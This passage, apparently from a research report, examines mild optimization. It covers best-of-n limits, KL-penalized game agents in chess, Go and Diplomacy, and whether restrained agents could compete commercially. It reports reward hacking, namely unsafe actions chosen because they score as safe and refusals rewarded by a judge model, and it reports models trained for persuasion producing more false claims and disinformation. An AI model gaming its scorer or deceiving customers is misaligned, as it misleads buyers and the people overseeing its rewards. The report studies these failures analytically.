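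Filtering out movements that look unsafe doesn't solve the problem. When the object positions were wrong, a rule that rejected every movement with a predicted violation still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions at n = 5 and in 161 at n = 75. With more candidates, the system was more likely to find one that was dangerous but looked safe.

The researchers also tried recalibrating the weights on the progress and safety scores, following *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which calibrates the weights of several scoring models to reduce reward hacking. Safe completions rose from 52.3% to 53.9% with an arm that responded too strongly, but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% with one that responded too weakly. With wrong object positions, the calibration set the safety weight to zero, and both safe completions and violations increased.

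### Finding the best setting

Limiting the number of samples (n) sacrifices performance when the scorer is reliable. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and a checker passes every right answer and no wrong ones, best-of-10 succeeds 9.6% of the time, best-of-100 63%, and best-of-1,000 over 99.9%. Stopping at n = 10 would therefore give up most of the available performance. If the checker also passes 1% of wrong answers, success levels off at about 50% but doesn't decline, so stopping early still doesn't improve accuracy. True performance falls as n grows only when bad answers tend to score higher than good ones near the top of the score range.

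An operator can look for a peak in true quality by running best-of-n at several values of n on typical prompts and judging the answers it returns. Ten values of n and 600 prompts require up to 6,000 judgements. If each answer is judged right or wrong, each success rate can still have a standard error of 2 points. That is precise enough to detect the collapse on BigBench-Hard, but not to choose confidently between two neighbouring values of n. Using the same prompts for every n makes the comparison somewhat more precise. HedgeTune can estimate the whole curve of quality against n from one set of answers, but it requires true scores for answers across the full range, including the rare ones at the top.

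The true measure might be a human expert, a slow test or a stronger model. If it is practical to apply it to every answer, the operator should use it as the scorer. Calibration is most useful when the true measure is practical for a few thousand answers but not for daily use. A stronger model can also be fooled, as the refusals that earned top marks from gpt-oss-120b showed, and the calibration would then favour too large an n. The operator also has to repeat the calibration when the model, the scorer or the mix of prompts changes.

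Hsu and colleagues try to avoid some of this work by using only the proxy scores to set the restraint separately for each prompt. Their method examines roughly the top √n scores. It moves towards the cautious chi-squared rule when many answers score near the maximum possible, and towards soft best-of-n when high scores are rare. In their tests, it reached higher true rewards than the chi-squared rule and avoided the later decline of best-of-n. The estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and the method has its own settings to tune. It also can't distinguish an accurate scorer from a faulty one that produces the same spread of scores, so an operator still needs some true measurements to know whether restraint is helping.

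## KL-regularized players in competitive games

A KL penalty that ties an agent to human play makes it weaker in two-player zero-sum games. In the seven-player board game Diplomacy, where players also need each other's help, a light penalty has not measurably weakened agents and may have helped them. Agents built around such penalties also did much better against people than an agent trained only by self-play. Most of that advantage seems to come from predicting people, because the winning agents penalized their own moves very lightly.

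Games are the most direct test of competitiveness in this literature. Mild agents and maximizers can play in the same match, and the final score is the true goal, so nobody needs a second reward model to judge the result. Each agent still uses a proxy reward, because it can't calculate to the end of the game and has to estimate how good each position is. But if errors in that estimate do harm, the agent loses games. The main drawback is that a score depends on the opponents as well as the agent.

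### Searching with a penalty

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a method for choosing moves that are both strong and close to human play. The reference policy is a neural network trained to imitate people. At each turn, the agent maximizes the expected value of the game, given what the other players do, minus a KL penalty of strength β (λ in the paper).

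The other players' best choices depend on the agent's choice, so piKL simulates the turn over several hundred rounds. In each round, every simulated player draws an action from its current policy. For each player, piKL then computes the average payoff each possible action would have earned against the opponents' actions so far. It updates the player's policy by starting from the reference policy and making actions with higher averages exponentially more likely, following the formula for the best KL-penalized policy. After the last round, the agent plays the average of its policies over all rounds.

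In a two-player zero-sum game, this process leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium. At an exact equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. With piKL, neither can gain more than

β ln(1/p),

where p is the reference policy's probability for its least likely action.

In one example game, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. The first player's reference policy shows heads 80% of the time, and the second player's shows heads half the time. Without a penalty, both should show heads half the time. If both have a penalty with β = 0.1, the first player shows heads 51.3% of the time, so a rival who always showed tails would win 51.3% of the rounds. At β = 1, the first player shows heads 76% of the time, and the same rival would win 76% of the rounds. The guarantee is loose, since at β =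 0.1 it allows a gain of up to 16 percentage points.

The same pattern appeared in Colonel Blotto, a two-player game in which each side divides ten coins among three fields. As β rose, the agent moved closer to its reference policy and a well-informed opponent could win more against it.

### Chess and Go

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero. The search explores moves with a high estimated value or high probability under a reference policy. Earlier work proved that this kind of search approximately solves a KL-penalized problem, although with the two policies in the KL divergence swapped. In chess, the reference policy was Maia, a network that imitates players on the website Lichess at a chosen rating. In Go, it was a network trained on professional games.

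The table gives results for five penalty strengths, with β calculated from the search settings. Each win rate comes from 1,000 games against the imitator without search, and a draw counts as half a win. Without search, the imitator predicted 53.2% of human moves in chess and 57.8% in Go.

| Approximate β | Chess win rate | Human chess moves predicted | Go win rate | Human Go moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
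| 1.4 | 72.2% | 53.6% | 73.2% | 58.1% |
| 0.7 | 79.5% | 54.0% | 80.5% | 58.3% |
| 0.3 | 88.0% | 54.3% | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| 0.14 | 92.2% | 53.8% | 94.6% | 58.1% |
| 0.07 | 94.4% | 52.4% | 96.4% | 57.1% |

All of these agents easily beat the imitator, and most also predicted people better than it did. But the win rate kept rising as the penalty weakened, even after the agent had become less human-like. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point gap gives the stronger player 10-to-1 odds of winning, the chess agent that best predicted people was about 145 points weaker than the one with the lightest penalty. In Go, the gap was about 230 points.

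These figures probably understate the gap to a full optimizer, because the researchers didn't play their agents against a superhuman engine and the chess imitator is weaker than the club-level players it copies. In their tests, the networks of KataGo, a leading Go program that learned by playing itself, matched only 35% to 43% of professionals' moves. Very strong play differs a great deal from human play, so a tight penalty for departing from human play would rule out much of that stronger play.

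The reference policy matters more here than the penalty. AlphaZero uses the same kind of search, so it too has an implicit KL penalty, but its reference policy is its own network, which improves throughout training. The penalty also weakens as the search gets longer.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested a penalty towards a strong, non-human reference policy. They started with a network from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero that had learned to imitate the engine's search and can play at master strength without searching. They trained it further by self-play for about 2,000 steps, with and without a penalty for moving away from the original network, using equal compute. The penalized versions had the highest ratings, at or slightly above the original network's. Without any regularization, self-play collapsed onto a single line of play, and the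 network became much worse at deep combinations. Its probability of finding a full five-move checkmate fell to 7% of the original network's.

A penalty can therefore help even in a two-player zero-sum game, by keeping the network's probabilities for good moves from falling too early in training. But training recovered no puzzle solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. In the newly solved puzzles, the original had ranked the correct move second or third. The run was also short and started from a strong network, whereas AlphaZero reached superhuman strength without a fixed reference policy.

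### Light and heavy penalties in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player who controls 18 centres wins. If nobody does, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Scores always add up to 100%, so equal players average 14.3%. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and players can seldom win without such help. In the "no-press" version that these experiments use, players can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their orders.

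Jacob and colleagues first tested piKL by putting one piKL agent in games with six copies of the human imitator. In a second test, they drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight agents, some human-like and others built to search for an equilibrium. The last column gives the score in that pool of the strongest agent that searched without a penalty.

| β | Score against six imitators | Score in the mixed pool | Unpenalized agent in the same pool |
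|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| 0 | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

Against six imitators, the agent with β = 0.001 scored about 6 points more than the same search without a penalty (the paper's text rounds this to 5%), with a standard error of 2.4 points. The true gain is probably smaller, because the researchers picked the best of five penalty strengths. In the mixed pool, the agent's lead of 1.6 points could be due to chance. A light penalty therefore did not measurably reduce the agent's score in this game, and it made the agent better at predicting human moves than unpenalized search.

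With the heaviest penalty, β = 0.1, the agent predicted human play as well as the imitator did, but it gained only about a fifth as much over the imitator's 14.3% score as unpenalized search did. It was also easier to exploit. A single imitator scored 8.3% against six agents with β = 0.1, but only 1.8% against six with β = 0.001.

In the right-or-wrong examples from the theory, a penalty of β = 0.1 still let an answer become 22,000 times as likely. The same penalty restricts the agent much more in Diplomacy, because one turn seldom changes the expected score by much. Suppose one set of orders has an expected score 0.01 higher than another. Relative to the reference policy's proportions, the agent favours the higher-scoring orders by a factor of only 1.1 at β = 0.1, but by a factor of 22,000 at β = 0.001. The β = 0.001 penalty, which did not reduce performance, is therefore a weak safeguard,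 at least against a harmful move that appears to raise the expected score.

The unpenalized agents in this comparison were also mild. At each turn, they chose from at most 30 sets of orders, all drawn from the human imitator. This resembles best-of-n with n = 30, so even with β at zero, an agent would hardly ever consider a move that people never make. The experiment therefore measures how much performance an agent already close to human play loses when a penalty is added.

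### A tournament against people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined piKL with self-play training. In their version, each simulated player draws its β at random from a set of values, which represents a population of people and agents who stick to human habits to different degrees. They trained two variants of the resulting agent, Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low trained with β values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

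The KL-regularized agent was compared with two others. The best-response agent trained with no penalty on its own moves, against simulated opponents that copied people. DORA learned from scratch by playing itself, with no human data and no penalty. An earlier paper had shown that DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played badly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself. The method was the same in both cases, so the change in results is good evidence that the number of players matters.

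The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was an AI but not which one. Each agent played 50 games. The table also gives the agents' scores in a separate pool of only AI agents.

| Agent | Elo in the tournament | Average score against people | Score in the pool of agents |
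|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| Best-response agent | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the Diplodocus agents ranked first and third by Elo. The best human had a rating of 162 and an average score of 25% over 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are large, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly separate it from the best-response agent. However, the 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck.

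Diplodocus's lead over the best-response agent is much clearer in the pool of agents, but that pool favoured Diplodocus. Five of the pool's eight baseline agents used the same kind of penalized search, so Diplodocus had trained against players much like them.

DipLLM, a later Diplomacy agent (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), fits the same pattern. It is a language model trained to reproduce the choices of piKL search. In a pool of five agents, it scored 23.0%. Cicero, a Meta agent that also learned with a form of piKL, scored 20.8%, and DORA scored 5.7%. DipNet, which only imitates people, scored 1.8%, so closeness to human play wasn't enough to win. No people took part, and the agents played without search. The agents also differed in size and training data, so the scores don't show how much the penalty contributed.

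### What the winning agents penalized

During a game, Diplodocus assumes that each player's β could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1. It predicts what such players would do, then chooses its own move with β = 0.0001, except on the opening turn, when it uses 0.01 so that its openings are varied and human-like. After that turn, Diplodocus is close to a maximizer with a good model of people. In the earlier experiments, β = 0.0001 gave almost the same results as no penalty. If one set of orders is worth 0.01 more than another, this setting lets the agent favour it by a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

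The best-response agent, which had a human model but trained with no penalty on its own moves, had an Elo rating 139 points above that of DORA, the self-play agent. Diplodocus-High, the top agent, was another 62 points higher. By this estimate, roughly 70% of the gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High came from training against human-like opponents. The remaining 30% is within the margin of error, and it doesn't measure the effect of the agent's own penalty alone. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute Diplodocus's success largely to a more realistic model of other players. The best-response agent learned to exploit an imitator that blunders more than people do, whereas Diplodocus also prepared for opponents who avoid serious mistakes.

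Adding the penalty only when the agent chooses its moves brought little or no benefit. Combining the new search with networks trained only to imitate people barely changed the score in the pool. The large improvement came from also using the penalty in self-play, where the agent learned how good each position is if everyone keeps playing in a fairly human way.

Starting self-play from human data wasn't enough. An agent that began as an imitator and trained without a penalty scored 15% in the pool of agents, only slightly more than DORA. A version that kept drawing its candidate moves from the original imitator throughout training scored 20%. Unrestrained training evidently led the agent away from conventions the other players followed.

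The cooperative card game Hanabi shows how a penalty can make partners more predictable. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Jacob and colleagues gave the agents a search that assumes the partner follows a known policy learned from people. When only one of two players searched, that assumption was correct, and the best penalty raised the average score from 22.8 to 23.1 out of 25. When both searched, each player's deviations from the policy made the other's assumption wrong, and the pair scored 20.0 without a penalty and 23.7 with the best one.

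In Hanabi, a KL penalty on the agent's own moves helped because its partner relied on those moves being familiar. The agent was playing with copies of itself, so the result might not carry over to human partners.

### Rivals, partners and customers

Diplomacy is also zero-sum in the strict sense, since its scores add up to a constant, but two of the seven players can both gain at the expense of the other five. Many commercial activities have this structure, because a company competes with its rivals but needs suppliers and customers to cooperate. Others are closer to chess. If two trading programs are trying to buy the same mispriced share, the slower or less accurate one gets nothing, and behaving like a human trader gives a program no advantage.

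In contests like chess, the winning agents are built for strength. According to *Chessformer* (2026), Stockfish is generally considered the strongest chess engine, with Leela Chess Zero often a close second, and models of human play form a separate line of research. A penalty for departing from human behaviour would probably be a serious handicap in such contests. A developer could instead use a superhuman reference policy, as in Miłosz and colleagues' experiment, but the penalty would then only keep the agent close to a system that may itself be unsafe.

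Human-like play can also be the goal, as in a practice opponent or chess tutor. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined the latest version of Maia with Stockfish's search. This raised accuracy in predicting the moves of very strong online players from 60.1% to 66.1%. The test did not measure how strongly the combined system plays.

The Diplomacy results suggest that a company gains a great deal from an agent that understands people when those people are its partners or customers, but they give much less reason to restrain the agent. A rival can train a good model of human behaviour and then maximize against it, as the best-response agent did. In the tournament, that agent scored at most a few points below Diplodocus, which was itself nearly unrestrained.

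Customers might still prefer to deal with a milder agent, but an anonymous tournament can't measure this because nobody can build a reputation. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to review games without knowing which agent had played in them. All three chose one of the Diplodocus agents as their preferred partner. One thought that the best-response agent signalled friendship to everyone and then betrayed them when it had the chance. The same expert liked Diplodocus-Low partly because its changes of alliance were predictable, but added that other players could exploit this. Two of the experts called Diplodocus-Low the strongest agent, while the third considered it very weak.

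A human reference policy is also less useful when fewer of the other players are human. If AI agents do more of the buying and negotiating, a model of human habits will predict less of the behaviour an agent encounters. Pure self-play isn't necessarily better. Bakhtin and colleagues note that two equally well-trained self-play agents can each do very badly among copies of the other, because they have learned incompatible conventions. A shared reference policy could prevent this, as it did for the two partners in Hanabi, but every company would have to keep its agents close to that policy, even if it could gain by departing from it.

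## Whether gaps of this size would decide market share

If buyers chose between mild and unrestrained agents the way they have chosen between language models so far, most of the measured performance gaps would drive away few of a supplier's customers. The same gaps could put a supplier out of business in a market where buyers can reliably detect small differences and all choose the best product. None of the experiments described so far involved selling anything, so this estimate relies on arithmetic and on evidence from the market for ordinary models.

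### From a performance gap to a market share

A simple model treats each purchase as a noisy contest and borrows the Elo formula from chess. A buyer who compares two products prefers the one rated d points higher with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 10 points wins about 51% of these comparisons, and a lead of 100 points wins about 64%.

Differences in accuracy fit the same formula. Suppose a buyer gives both products one task and prefers the one that solves it, choosing at random if both succeed or both fail. The probability that the buyer chooses the more accurate product is then 50% plus half the difference in accuracy. The table applies this to gaps from earlier experiments. Its last column is for a market of ten suppliers, where one sells the milder version and nine sell the stronger one. If all ten products were equal, each supplier would have 10% of the market.

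| Gap between milder and stronger version | Stronger version's wins | Elo lead | Milder supplier's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Han and colleagues, β = 0.001: 0.6 points of accuracy | 50.3% | 2 | 9.9% |
| Maths, Ackermann and colleagues' smaller model, β = 0.05: 7.9 points | 54% | 28 | 8.7% |
| Multiplication, Li and colleagues, β = 0.3: 15.7 points | 58% | 55 | 7.5% |
| Chess, most human-like agent against lightest penalty | 70% | 145 | 4.6% |
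| Go, same comparison | 79% | 230 | 2.9% |

Only the chess and Go gaps are large enough that the milder supplier would lose more than half its share. With a faulty reward, the penalized product can win. When a language model judged the maths answers, the penalty raised one model's accuracy by 53.6 points, enough to win 77% of comparisons.

In a winner-take-all market, any reliable lead wins everything, so the size of the gap matters only because smaller gaps are harder to detect. A product with a 10-point Elo lead wins a contest 51% of the time. If a buyer runs 100 contests and gives the whole contract to the product that wins more of them, the better product gets it 61% of the time, rising to 99.8% with 10,000 contests.

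Small gaps can also build up when suppliers reinvest what they earn. If one supplier's growth rate is higher than another's by g, the ratio of their sizes grows as e^(gt), and equal shares become two to one after (ln 2)/g. That takes about 69 months if the gap is 1% a month, seven months if it is 10%, and 58 years if it is 0.1%.

A percentage loss in performance usually produces a smaller percentage-point gap in growth rates. In the sales example, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 earned about 5% less than the maximizer. If reinvested profits let the maximizer's company grow by 2% a month, the quantilizer's company would grow by 1.9%. From an equal start, the maximizer's company would take 58 years to become twice as large as the quantilizer's. If the maximizer's company grew by 20% a month, the same 5% loss would let it become twice as large in about 5.8 years.

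### Counting the gap in days

A loss can also be expressed as a delay, the time a developer would have to wait for general progress to make up for it. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on this index rose by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026. At that rate, a loss of one point is equivalent to a delay of about 26 days.

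The conversion was accurate to about a day in at least one case. The Chinese developer Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3. The best model then available scored 162.5, and the difference converts to 134 days. A leading model had first passed 157.3 on 5 March, 133 days before Kimi K3's release.

The experiments on KL penalties don't provide the numbers needed to convert the measured losses into days in the same way, because they usually test one skill, such as maths, while the index reflects "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". A penalty that lowers maths scores could leave scores on most of the other benchmarks unchanged, or preserve abilities that unpenalized training would have damaged.

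A one-point gain in accuracy also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of index points. Success rates typically follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, rising quickly in the middle and slowly near the top. On such a curve, going from 97% to 97.6% takes roughly nine to ten times as much improvement as going from 50% to 50.6%. The conversion also depends on how steep each benchmark's curve is.

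Most of the experiments used small models, which the index measures less precisely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that smaller models are covered less thoroughly because Epoch prioritizes the strongest ones. The 90% interval for Llama 3.1-8B, which is typical in size for these experiments, is 104 to 121. Even for Claude Fable 5, the best model in the September data, the interval is 159.3 to 165.8, so the index couldn't reliably detect a loss worth 26 days.

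To measure the delay directly, a developer would have to train the same large model with and without the restraint and run both on the full set of benchmarks. The loss might also change with scale, so a result from a small model could be misleading even if the conversion were exact.

### How buyers have chosen between models

The best public evidence on demand comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use there from January to April 2025 and found that new models gained users quickly and that their use settled within a few weeks.

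However, a better score and a lower price weren't enough to win most of the demand. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark and cost $1.25 per million tokens, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 60.4% and cost $3, was still used more at the end of the period. That 12.5-point difference is larger than most of the losses measured for KL penalties with checkable rewards. The comparison is early, though, because Gemini had been out for less than three weeks, at first in a free version with usage limits.

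Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the OpenRouter data to December 2025 and added records of individual firms' purchases from Microsoft Azure. They found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same score on an index of intelligence. Open models' share of use nevertheless rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (The paper's introduction describes the share as consistently below 30%, which conflicts with these figures.)

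Many buyers don't pay for the strongest model. In December 2025, the best model scored above 0.7 on the intelligence index, but about 90% of tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less. The models people used averaged 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. A small loss of capability would matter little to someone who already translates with a model far below the best.

Demirer and colleagues also compared companies that host the same open model and so sell almost the same product. A host that cut its price by 10% got about 12% more use, whereas in a winner-take-all market the cheapest host would get nearly all the business. Hosts do differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some customers, partly by price, so the figure doesn't reflect buyers' choices alone.

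On average, a model that scored one point higher on the intelligence index (here on a scale of 0 to 100) cost about 3% to 5% more. A developer whose model lost one point might keep its customers by charging a few per cent less. This inference relies on average prices and assumes that buyers would treat the milder model like any other model with the same score.

Customers moved much more readily between versions from one developer than between developers. As use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one, while demand for the main rival models barely changed. Users later moved from 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way, although many stayed with the older model. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.7 is 7.5 points above the 3.5 version it replaced, but Claude 4 Sonnet is only 0.5 points above 3.7, well within the margin of error. The size of the gap evidently didn't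 determine whether people switched.

Choosing between versions in one model family is the closest these data come to choosing between a mild agent and an unrestrained one from the same developer. The brand and surrounding tools stay the same, and Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 cost almost the same. If a developer offered both kinds of agent at one price, many of its customers would probably move to whichever looked better, even if the difference were small. A developer that sold only the mild agent would have more protection, because fewer customers switch between brands.

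The leading model on OpenRouter usually held its place for only a few months. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 existed that February. If a lead lasts 90 days, a developer whose release is 26 days late could lose up to 29% of its time at the top. It would probably lose a smaller share of its revenue, since many customers buy models that aren't in first place.

By mid-2025, nearly half of the firms in the Azure data used several models in a given month, up from about a quarter in mid-2023. But most of those firms did over 90% of their work with one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the firms were experimenting with the others. Each firm's choice is therefore close to winner-take-all, even though the market as a whole is divided. A supplier of mild-optimization models could lose a particular contract over a small performance gap without losing much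 of the market, because other firms have different needs.

A shorter 2026 account by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, subtitled *How Firms Buy and Sell AI*, again describes a 90% price difference and frequent turnover among the leaders.

### What the demand data cannot identify

These studies can't isolate the effect of quality on demand, because models that differ in quality also differ in brand, speed, price and how well they work with particular tools. Fradkin suggests that users may also have preferred Claude's "vibes", which benchmarks don't capture. A mild agent would lose more customers than this section's arithmetic predicts if its vibes were worse than its scores implied, and fewer if they were better.

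The studies of new releases compare demand before and after a launch, so anything else that happened at the same time could distort the result. For example, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share within a week, but it was free on a popular coding app. The price estimates have a similar weakness, because hosts may change their prices in response to demand.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Nearly half of recent use was for programming, and much of the rest was for role-play. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly. Use is measured in tokens, so a model that writes longer answers appears more popular than one that does the same work in fewer tokens.

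A developer could settle much of this by randomly giving some customers a restrained version of a model and others an unrestrained version, at the same price and under the same name, and comparing how many stayed. The experiment would need to run long enough for rare failures to affect customers' decisions, since avoiding such failures is the main benefit of a mild design.

### Training models to win customers

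*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest to measuring the benefit of harder optimization. El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, to sell electronics, campaign for political candidates and write social media posts about the news. For each task, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

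One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict what each simulated person thought of the messages. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the results for false claims and other harms. The table gives results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | False claims, before and after |
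|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, then 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, then 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, then 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, then 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, then 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, then 5.5% |

The largest gain, a 57.5% win rate, equals an Elo lead of about 53 points. In a two-product market, that would give the trained model 35% more users than the original. El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the advantage in sales was not limited to simulated customers.

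El and Zou measured five kinds of harm across the two models, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Only disinformation in Llama's social media posts decreased.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more exact than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning alone, Llama's deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and method. The gains are also measured in percentage points above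 an even split, while the increases in harm are measured relative to low starting rates.

It isn't clear that deception caused the gains. With rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its win rate was only 50.1%. Llama gained social media engagement while making fewer false claims. A training method that prevented the false claims might therefore have kept much of the commercial advantage. El and Zou didn't test a KL penalty, but they cite work by Kaczér and colleagues in which one reduced a related kind of misalignment and also lowered performance.

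The study also provides little evidence of how much a maximizer would gain over a mild agent. Imitating the better of two messages is close to best-of-2, a mild method that can beat the original model at most two-thirds of the time. Harder optimization could win more customers and produce more false claims, or customers could start to notice the false claims.

Deception may later cost sellers money through refunds, fines or lost trust, and the simulation leaves these costs out. If each pitch competes for one customer, the Llama model trained with text feedback won 59 more sales per 1,000 pitches than an even split and made about three more misleading pitches. Each extra misleading pitch would have to cost the seller the profit from 18 or 19 sales to cancel the gain. US law prohibits deceptive sales practices, but a seller who expects to be caught only rarely could still profit from them.

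### A loss that one developer accepted

Moonshot accepted a measurable loss of capability for a different safety reason when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company planned to publish the model's weights, which it could not recall afterwards, so it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, which means it failed twice as often. A rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%.

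Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes later stages of training that used much more computing power than Kimi K3's and included reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The training was not mild optimization, because Moonshot changed what the model could learn from but didn't limit how strongly it was optimized for a score.

The 9.5-point loss is still a useful comparison because it is larger than most of the losses from KL penalties in maths training. It shows that a developer in a competitive market will sometimes give up that much on a skill it considers dangerous. But few of Moonshot's customers buy a model to exploit software flaws. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test much closer to what they pay for, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A mild design could lower performance on every task, including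 the profitable ones, and Moonshot's decision is not evidence that a developer would accept a 9.5-point loss on those.

Progress between releases also made the loss less visible. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the hacking tasks, so a customer who upgraded would see a large improvement even after the cuts. A developer could likewise introduce a mild design alongside other improvements that more than make up for the lost performance. Customers who compared the new model with a rival's would still notice the gap.

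### When a small gap matters

The table lists the features of a task or market that seem most important. The last column separates what the evidence shows from what is only arithmetic or inference.

| Feature | Effect of a small gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One prize, with enough contests for luck to average out | Decisive | Arithmetic |
| Many steps that must all succeed | Often decisive | Arithmetic |
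| Fast growth paid for from profits | Decisive after some years | Arithmetic |
| Mild and full versions from one developer at the same price | Probably decisive | Inference from Claude releases |
| Weaker models already do the job | Negligible | Demand data |
| Rival products differ in price, speed or tools | Usually small | Demand data, but not for mild agents |
| Buyers pay for harms that the score leaves out | Small, or in the mild agent's favour | Inference from experiments with faulty rewards |

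If two automated trading programs compete for the same mispriced shares thousands of times a day, the slightly better one could take most of the profit. Translation is at the other extreme, since buyers already choose models well below the best available. Customer service probably falls in between, because a company can measure how many complaints an agent resolves but also cares about price and whether the agent makes promises it shouldn't.

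Errors compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes a 50-step job 78% of the time, compared with 61% for an agent at 99%. For a 500-step job, the figures are 8.2% and 0.7%. The gap would be smaller for agents that can notice and repair their mistakes, but none of the experiments described so far has measured how a KL penalty affects that ability.

Small performance gaps may decide more of the market as agents take on longer jobs. Demand data from 2025 mostly cover requests that a model could answer in one go or that a programmer supervised closely, so they may understate how much buyers of long, unsupervised work will pay for reliability. Those buyers are also the most exposed to rare, expensive failures. Whether they would choose a mild agent depends on how often an unrestrained one fails in that way and who pays for the damage.
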